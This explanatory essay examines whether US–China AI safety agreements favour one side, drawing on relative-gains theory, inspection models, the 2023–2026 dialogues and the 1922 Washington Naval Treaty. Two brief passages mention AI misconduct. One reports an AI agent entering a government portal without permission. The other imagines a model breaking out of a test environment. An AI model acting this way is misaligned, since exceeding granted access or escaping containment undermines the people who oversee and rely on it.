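# US–China AI safety agreements and the fear that they favour one side

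## How a joint safety agreement can favour one side

In an AI safety agreement, two or more governments commit to limit, slow or monitor the development of artificial intelligence to lower the risk of serious accidents and misuse. The United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, have begun to agree on such measures while competing for the lead. Each suspects the other of using safety as leverage, that is, of seeking concessions by threatening to withhold or impose something its rival cares about. Governments had the same suspicion when they negotiated over battleships, nuclear weapons and tariffs. Those negotiations offer evidence on whether a safety agreement between unequal rivals can do more than serve one of them.

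Calling an agreement a "tool" of the stronger party can mean two things. The mild complaint is that it gives one party more than the other, which is true of almost any agreement. The far more serious complaint is that it leaves a party worse off than having no agreement. The stronger party here is the state that leads, at the time of negotiation, in whatever the agreement limits, so a country can be the stronger party in talks about chips and the weaker one in talks about ships.

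Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or computing services to another country. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which lets a developer gain some of a rival's progress without matching the rival's compute.

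### Five ways to tilt a deal

The limits are the most visible of the five. A limit constrains only a country that could otherwise exceed it. If two governments ban training runs above a size that only one of them can reach, only that country gives anything up. An agreement can also favour one side through what it leaves out. If it caps chips but not the methods that get more out of each chip, it favours the country with the better methods.

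The order in which each side must act can also favour one of them. If the weaker party has to open its data centres to foreign visitors before the stronger party relaxes its export controls, it has met its full obligation in return for only a promise, and it cannot take back what the visitors learned. If the order is reversed, the stronger party carries the risk, because it cannot recall chips it has already shipped.

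Even if an agreement's limits and timing are fair, verifying compliance through on-site inspections may benefit one side more than the other. Inspectors who visit the other side's facilities to count chips may also learn what the chips are for, who works there and where the sites are vulnerable.

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. It lets a state with more to withhold use its advantages in trade or technology in talks about safety. Linkage can also become a means of enforcement. If one country sells chips its rival needs, and the agreement makes those sales conditional on safe conduct, the seller in practice both decides whether a breach has occurred and imposes the penalty. The buyer has no comparable penalty unless it supplies something the seller badly needs.

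A clause that lets either party leave on six months' notice can favour one side, even though it applies equally to both. A state that has kept its factories and engineers can get back to its old level quickly, while a state that gave up scarce imported hardware may not be able to replace it. The first state can then threaten to leave in every later dispute, and the other has to take the threat seriously.

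### Ninety units against ten

The problem of limits is clearer with an example in which side A holds 90 units of something dangerous and side B holds 10. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of the real gap in compute. In the last arrangement below, A's allowance falls by 10 units a year and B's rises by 10 until the two are equal.

| Arrangement | A | B | Ratio | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
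| Freeze | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Halving by both | 45 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Convergence, after two years | 70 | 30 | 2.3 to 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Convergence, after four years | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 100 |

A freeze, which holds each side at its present level, lets A keep what it has but stops B from catching up. The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) describes the 1993 border agreement between China and India this way. The agreement reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed in 1962, so India, which wanted more, took a relative loss regardless of any goodwill that followed. A freeze does not always favour the leader, however. If both sides would otherwise double their holdings in a year, from 90 and 10 units to 180 and 20, the gap would grow from 80 to 160, and B might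 be glad to stop. If only B were doubling every year, it would hold 80 units after three years, and a freeze today would favour A.

The equal ceiling is parity, meaning both sides get the same limit whatever each held before. A scraps 80 units and B scraps none, so A will want to know what it gets in return.

If A has 90 units and B has 10, halving both keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 but cuts the gap from 80 to 40. A can present this as a large concession and B can present it as no change, and both are arithmetically correct. Whether the ratio or the gap matters depends on what the units are for. If they earn shares of a market, the ratio matters, and A has nine tenths of the market before and after. If each unit on one side cancels a unit on the other, as an interceptor might cancel a missile, the gap matters, and A's lead has halved.

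A proportional cut can also favour the stronger side by taking the weaker one below a threshold. Suppose training a frontier model takes 8 units, and an agreement halves A's capacity from 90 units to 45 and B's from 10 to 5. Before the cut, both sides can train a frontier model. Afterwards, A can train five at once and B cannot train any. With nuclear weapons, a threshold can work the other way. If a handful of warheads that would survive an attack is enough to deter one, B may be safe with 5 and have little reason to care about A's 45.

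Gradual convergence would give B the most in the long run, but A would take the step that ends its lead only in the final year, when it has the strongest reason to walk out. Gradual convergence also does nothing for safety if the danger grows with the total, which stays at 100 throughout, whereas the equal ceiling cuts it to 20. The fairest arrangement therefore need not be the safest, and two governments that agree about the danger can still disagree about every row of the table.

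### When unequal gains block a deal

Would a state really turn down a deal that benefits it because its rival benefits more? Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, held that it often would. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to watch its position relative to the others, and today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Relative gains are what one side gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. Grieco put the idea into a formula:

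U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is the partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds the difference. Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero, so the state accepts, although Grieco's verbal argument implies that it should refuse. If k is above 25/35, or about 0.71, the state gives up a gain of 25 to deny its rival 60. An outsider cannot use the formula to work out whether a particular government's k is above or below 0.71, so the formula describes the worry better than it predicts behaviour.

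Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for safety agreements, is that Grieco compared the two payoffs with each other and neglected what would happen without a deal. A state may loathe that an ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. If both governments believed that uncontrolled AI could ruin them, they would accept a lopsided agreement for the same reason. Their willingness would depend on how strongly they believed it, though, and a government that thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger will still compare the payoffs of 25 and 60.

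Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), a reply to Grieco, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but argued that they matter less once there are more than two. It also argued that they matter much less where the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither cheated. Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) applied a similar argument to trade after the Cold War, when there were several powers and shifting alliances. It argued that a state in those conditions gains little security by cutting back its economic cooperation with any one power. Neither argument does much to ease the concern about relative gains in AI, because talks between Washington and Beijing are close to the two-actor case, where Snidal accepted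 that relative gains impede cooperation.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a game-theoretic model to tie the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. Earlier writers had traced the dispute to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, the same state may ignore a rival's larger gain in one setting and refuse a deal over it in another. This seems the most useful of the replies for a negotiator, who can do little about a government's character but can sometimes make it harder for the side that gains more to use that gain against its partner.

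States that want a deal can still get stuck on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that the prospect of a long future together helps to sustain a bargain, because a state that cheats has more to lose. It also gives each side reason to hold out longer for better terms, because it will have to live with them. Two states could agree that some limit is better than none and still spend years arguing over whether it should be a freeze or a cut by half.

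### What the inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control because inspections would reveal more than whether they are cheating. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can make cheating visible by allowing inspections.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches. The first state stays honest if what it stands to lose by cheating is at least as large as the temptation. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, and with some of the letters changed, the condition is:

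[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − c

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus that both sides save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward and later take away. G is the value of the new weapons compared with the punishment, and c is the cost of the effort. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and c = 1, the temptation is 5, and the deal holds when τ is at least 0.44. Detection must be more likely when a successful cheat would gain more, so raising G to 80, with the rest unchanged, raises the minimum τ to 0.67.

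That sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting side learns so much militarily useful information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. In their model, if there were no maximum, the two sides could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

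Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is a stark example of how weapons inspections can threaten the side being inspected. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

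The evidence for Saddam's motive is good. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without this trade-off, full inspection would have reassured Washington and avoided the war. That is harder to accept, because by their own account Washington was working to remove him throughout those years.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what is limited and which state holds it. Items that are small, quick to make or useful to both civilians and militaries need more intrusive checks. Inspection also exposes a secretive state more than an open one, because less about it is already public. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels, with cyber weapons. They do not discuss AI, but it appears to have features of both. A large data centre is hard to hide, but what runs inside it cannot be seen from outside, and the same machines may serve hospitals, a company's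 most valuable model and an army. A limit on the number of large data centres might therefore need few visits, while a limit on what developers train would need the kind of access that each side has most reason to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman suggest easing the problem by having a third party inspect and report only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust this third party, and neither side could be allowed to infiltrate it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Better sensors could also let each side watch from outside. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that new monitoring tools, including small satellites and AI itself, can help spies as well as inspectors when they collect or process more information, so better monitoring does not always make an agreement easier to reach.

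### Three questions for past negotiations

Theory can show how an agreement might favour one side, but not how often fears of this have proved right. Judging that requires asking three questions about each historical case: what the party that felt disadvantaged feared, what the other party offered in reply, and whether later events confirmed the fear. The last question is hardest to answer where a government refused to sign, because a treaty that never took effect leaves no record of whom it would have favoured.

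## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up an incident channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on its chips, data centres or models, and neither lets the other inspect anything. Most of the ways a deal can favour one side therefore barely apply yet. The exception is linkage, or tying AI to other issues, because the officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate tariffs.

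### Talks and a nuclear pledge, 2023 to 2024

US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the results of the meeting, and Biden told reporters afterwards that the two countries would bring their experts together. The two sides had promised only to meet about AI, so the only thing either could check was whether that meeting took place.

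The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government issued its own account. The American delegates raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which by then included export controls on advanced chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing brought in its science and industry ministries, economic planners and internet regulator in support. It seemed to regard the dialogue as part of building a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

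At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this. The United States had already made that promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so only China's commitment was new. The pledge did not require either side to give up weapons, and neither could verify that the other was keeping it. A foreign observer cannot see how a command centre reaches a decision, and an officer with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning may be only nominally in control.

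### The summits of May and September 2026

Donald Trump took the subject up again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, told a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. This was the second time the two countries had agreed to start talks. Guo was answering a question, and he gave no date, agenda or chief negotiator.

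Beijing had reasons unrelated to safety for wanting a dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, described China as trying to prolong the trade war truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A government with those aims benefits from regular meetings with Washington, whatever the agenda.

The first session took place on 20 September in New York, during a round of trade talks led by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, at the end of an account of economic consultations. Bessent pressed for an incident channel that weekend, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

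Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi instead said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. The two governments published their results within a day of each other.

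| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
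| Terminology | The two leaders agreed to use SI instead of AI | China "respects the US side's wording" |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions of the agreement together. They match so closely that the negotiators probably worked from a shared draft and differed only over what to call AI. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump objects that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

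The difference in terms could matter later, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. If a future American official read the term that way, a chatbot that leaked hospital records would count as an incident under Beijing's text but not under Washington's. That risk is small while the administration treats the two terms as synonyms.

The two governments also give different accounts of whether they agreed on the name. The White House reported that both leaders had adopted it, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Besides its remark about respecting the American wording, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. The ministry sounds as if it was being polite without having agreed. This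 is a reason to be cautious about more important claims that only one of the two governments makes.

The two governments did not settle how the channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, a weaker commitment than their September promise to establish one.

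If the channel opens, each side will be able to check that the other answers, but not that it has reported everything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A warning that an AI system had caused military alarm might belong on either the AI channel or a military crisis line, and the September texts do not specify which.

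### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His comments on the next round were an American official's expectations in a prepared speech. The September texts mention views on risks and benefits, but not testing.

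Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

The next day Bessent went further, telling the American business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. AsiaOne reported the remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

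Bessent's two sentences describe commitments of very different scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which field to photograph, while "major military actions" might cover only the opening of a war. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on the summit, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no specific limit on military systems.

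Beijing's general phrase is consistent with Bessent's account, but equally consistent with Xi having repeated his usual line about human control and the Americans having taken it as a military commitment. The 2024 Lima pledge was narrower than what Bessent claimed, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both governments recorded it.

Even a written version would be hard to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Military commanders also have reason to depart from such a rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. He supported the understanding, and argued that without clear limits on what must stay in human hands, commanders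 under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Someone would still press the button, so a human would still be involved in the sense that Bessent described.

The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published an outcome. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

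### Tariffs, chips and AI at one table

On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI "under" the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The spokesman was listing the results of the eighth round of trade talks, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reproduced his statement in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Officials prepared the November session within the same mechanism.

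This is a large change from Geneva, where diplomats and national security staff held the talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the May summit, said the trade teams were chosen because, after many rounds of negotiation, they had the most regular and stable channel between the two governments. It also predicted that the change of personnel would shift the dialogue towards trade, with progress centred on export controls and the governance of models.

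Neither government has publicly made an AI safety measure conditional on a tariff or a chip licence, but such a link is easy to make when the same officials discuss both AI and trade. If Bessent wanted Chinese laboratories to adopt a test before releasing a model, he could offer a trade concession in the same conversation. He Lifeng could reply that the test depends on looser chip controls. The delegates in Geneva had less to bargain with because they could not offer tariff concessions.

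The events of November 2026 show how closely chip controls and AI safety talks are now linked. American rules already restricted direct sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres in other countries. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to prevent this. The next day, Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety but left chips out of its account of the meeting.

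There is little public evidence that the administration timed the chip measures as leverage, tightening supply just before the summit so that it could offer to loosen it there. It announced no such offer, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed", which sounds like a settled policy. The measures also came during a spying controversy around Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, so domestic politics may explain the date. A Chinese official could still conclude from that week that agreeing to discuss safety had not protected China from a new restriction.

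Beijing did not cancel the summit or the session planned for 27 November, so for that week at least, both governments kept a dispute over chips from stopping their talks on AI. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the silence on chips did not surprise him, given Beijing's emphasis on the broader direction of relations.

It is uncertain how much leverage chips give Washington. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November. Bessent said they were ordering few of them while China built up its own industry, which would weaken any threat to cut off the supply. However, Washington's effort to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad suggests that they still have a use for them. Bessent also thought that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

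China also has leverage because it dominates the processing of rare earths and other critical minerals, which electronics and weapons makers need. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints much of the White House's September fact sheet, mentions American concerns about shortages of these minerals and reports that both sides would "continue to work" on returning shipments to appropriate levels. If Washington made chip sales conditional on safe conduct in AI, Beijing could respond by making mineral shipments conditional on chip sales. This weakens the worry that the seller of chips would both judge and enforce a safety agreement.

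Linking AI and trade in both directions also has a drawback, because a dispute over soya beans could delay a warning about a dangerous model. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and neither September text contains a promise to keep the incident channel open if the truce collapses. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, also speaking to The Straits Times, said that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. For the channel, that would mean named staff, a definition of an incident and some protection from trade deadlines.

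### Why each side distrusts the other's motives

On 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, technological monopolies, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, and Chinese diplomats raised them again at the Geneva talks seven months later.

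China then also proposed new institutions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

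These proposals suit China as well as the countries they are meant to help. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models for others to download, so wider use of open models would spread Chinese technology. Beijing would also find more support in a body where developing countries hold most of the votes than in direct talks with Washington. And an equal right to develop AI is, in practice, an argument against export controls. China's interest in the proposals doesn't make the complaint false. The controls do hold Chinese companies back, and Washington intends them to, arguing that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces.

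The American position is based on the value of staying ahead in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, made global dominance in AI a matter of national security and promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for the technology. At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Xi chaired, Trump said that the United States led the world in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He had said in September, after agreeing to the incident channel, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

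Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. If he is right, a shared limit that narrowed the gap would make Americans less safe even if both sides obeyed it. That leaves very little to negotiate except notices and methods, which may be why those are what the two sides have discussed. Beijing will also find it hard to tell whether an American proposal is meant to improve safety or to keep the lead, because Bessent has argued that the two are the same.

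Warnings about AI are now also suspected of favouring one side. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development, Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state media treated the call as an attempt to help the United States.

The agreements are mild compared with these suspicions. The United States has made real efforts to hold China back, but it did so through chip rules, not through the agreements. The dialogue has not required China to close a data centre or hand over a model. China has proposed global rules, but the United States has accepted none that would slow an American company. So far, neither country can plausibly claim that the AI agreements have left it worse off than it would be without them.

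### What notices and tests would give each side

An incident channel would mainly help keep each country from misreading the other's intentions. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government portal without permission. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American source and might have assumed that Washington ordered it. They could have learned from a prompt notice what had happened and how to stop it.

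A notice that a cyberattack was accidental would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident once the other side discovered it. The sender could make its account more credible by sharing technical records, but those might reveal how its systems work.

The country with the more capable models will probably see new kinds of failure first, and Bessent says that is the United States. Most of the early warnings would then go to China, which would learn what may go wrong with its own models in a few months. China might also learn roughly what American models can do. Chinese notices would instead help American officials judge how close a rival laboratory had come to the frontier, for example if China reported that one of its models had broken out of a test environment.

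Neither government could tell whether the other was reporting all of its serious AI incidents. Suppose American laboratories have ten a year, Chinese laboratories have four, and each government reports half. Beijing receives five notices and Washington receives two, but Washington cannot know whether those two are all of China's incidents or only half. It may also notice that it sends more notices than it receives, and start withholding some. American companies already publish some of their failures, which reduces the problem for Washington because a private notice of a public failure reveals little.

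Coe and Vaynman describe a problem with inspections: checking compliance can expose too much else. The problem is mild here because the sender chooses what to disclose and can stop well before disclosure becomes dangerous, but this leaves the receiver without proof.

Testing methods are easier to share than information about incidents, because a government can describe a test without describing any model tested with it. Suppose American researchers have a reliable way to find out whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon. If they share it with a Chinese laboratory that then uses it to catch a dangerous model before release, people in both countries are safer. The United States loses very little, since its own models are no weaker, so even a government that cares a good deal about relative gains could accept the exchange.

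Other tests are riskier to share. Researchers measure how well a model can attack computer networks by building realistic networks for it to attack, and another laboratory could use the same exercises to train a model to attack better. American officials are likely to resist sharing these exercises, given Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks. Chinese officials might resist because a government's choice of exercises gives a fair idea of which of its own weaknesses it worries about. A first exchange could leave out the exercises and cover only general procedure, such as when to test a model, who should run the test and what result should delay a release.

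## Naval ratios in the Washington Treaty of 1922

Five naval powers agreed in Washington on 6 February 1922 to limit their battleships, and three of them accepted lower limits than the other two. Japan could have 60 per cent of the tonnage of the United States or Britain. Its naval staff had insisted that the country needed at least 70 per cent to be safe, and some officers saw the result as both an insult and a danger. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and seven years later it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

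The United States, Britain and Japan were building warships against one another when the talks began. The American programme of 1916 included 16 battleships and battle cruisers, 15 of which were still unfinished in the autumn of 1921, according to Thomas Buckley in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had the largest fleet but would soon have fallen behind in modern ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding meant to talk sweetly to the other powers at first and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat gave the United States leverage because it could afford a race more easily than any other country.

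Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a list of ships to scrap and a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The final limits, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept that ratio:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
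|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, no power could start a new capital ship, in effect a battleship or battle cruiser, for ten years. No navy could inspect another's shipyards. Each government only had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, which was enough because battleships were hard to hide. The treaty's fairness therefore depended almost entirely on the ratios, which gave the United States parity with Britain. Japanese critics saw their own country's share as a freeze.

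### Why Japan asked for 70 per cent

Japanese planners expected one battle to decide a war with the United States. Japan would seize the American base in the Philippines, the American fleet would cross the Pacific to fight back, and the Japanese fleet would destroy it on arrival, as it had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. Sadao Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, reports that Tokyo obtained a confidential American war plan in October 1920. The Naval General Staff, which planned operations, concluded from such intelligence that the Americans needed at least three ships for every two of Japan's before they could attempt the crossing.

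The quarrel over ten percentage points followed from the planners' three-to-two rule. With Japan at 70 per cent, the Americans would have 1.43 tons for every Japanese ton, just under the 1.5 they needed. At 60 per cent they would have 1.67. Yet 70 per cent of 525,000 tons is 367,500, which is only 52,500 more than Japan got, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. A difference that small could decide a war only if the rule was as exact as the planners believed. Admiral Saito Makoto, who led the Japanese delegation at a later conference, treated 70 per cent as a guide for negotiators and doubted that national defence strictly required it.

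American admirals made similar calculations. Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese delegates in 1927 that even 50 per cent would practically give Japan parity in its home waters, and that 70 per cent would destroy the balance. If both navies were right about the battle, no ratio could have both protected Japan from an American attack and let the United States defend the Philippines.

Two admirals named Kato disagreed about the ratio inside the Japanese delegation, though both based their arguments on America's greater industrial capacity. Kato Kanji, the chief naval adviser, argued that the United States could build warships quickly once a war began, so Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime to win early. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to equality, so accepting 70 per cent was already a concession. In his view, Washington was dictating an "unequal treaty" that would replace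 Japan's naval supremacy in the Far East with American hegemony.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, thought the same industrial gap made a race pointless. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Almost as soon as he heard Hughes's proposal, he decided that Japan had to accept it. By the time Kato Kanji cabled his dissent to Tokyo without his chief's knowledge, Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the government's approval through his own channel.

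### What Japan received for 60 per cent

In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases near Japan. Article XIX barred all three powers from building new fortifications or naval bases, enlarging repair facilities or adding to coast defences in specified Pacific territories. These included the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, among them Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Kuriles. Japan's home islands were exempt. The United States could still develop Hawaii, thousands of miles from the expected battle.

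Kato Tomosaburo cared more about those bases than about the ratio. The ban reduced the American fleet's effective strength in the western Pacific, the waters that mattered to Japan, because battleships would have to return to Hawaii for repairs instead of docking at Guam. William Braisted, another historian in Goldstein and Maurer, shows that the ban complicated American planning. The US Navy's 1924 war plan called for a quick move to Manila Bay, but the army could not guarantee that it would hold a protected anchorage there until the fleet arrived. The 1929 plan was more cautious.

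The ban on fortifying Guam and the Philippines may also have required the United States to give up little, because Congress might never have funded the work. Such a promise, in which one side gives up little and the other gains something it values, is a good way to make an unequal limit acceptable.

Japan gained less than it seemed by keeping the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed the ship for scrapping, although the Japanese navy had commissioned it less than three weeks before the conference opened, and Japan insisted on keeping it. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes a compromise in which Japan kept *Mutsu*, the Americans finished *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and the British could build two new battleships, while all three scrapped more old ones. The deal left Japan with two battleships of the newest type and the United States with three, whereas each would otherwise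 have had one.

Japan's most valuable gain was the American promise to stop building. The United States completed only two of its 15 unfinished ships as battleships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* credits Kato Tomosaburo with seeing that cuts on both sides could benefit Japan, since a smaller American fleet would threaten it less.

### What the intercepted cables were worth

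Shortly before the conference, an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley broke Japan's diplomatic code. According to a U.S. Army history note, the office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Hughes regularly received the decoded messages during the negotiations, without the Japanese knowing. According to the NSA, today's American codebreaking agency, the messages showed that Japan would settle for a lower limit than its negotiators were seeking.

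The decoded cables could have gained Hughes at most 52,500 tons, the difference between what Japan asked for and what it accepted. Without them, he might have split the difference at 65 per cent and conceded 26,250 tons, less than one large battleship. He could refuse with confidence because he knew that refusal would not end the talks. But the cables did not create Japan's weakness, and Kato Tomosaburo was ready to give way for unrelated reasons. Both agencies also have an institutional interest in the success of American codebreaking. The United States still gave up the right to fortify its western Pacific bases, which suggests that Hughes had to make concessions even though he knew Japan's minimum.

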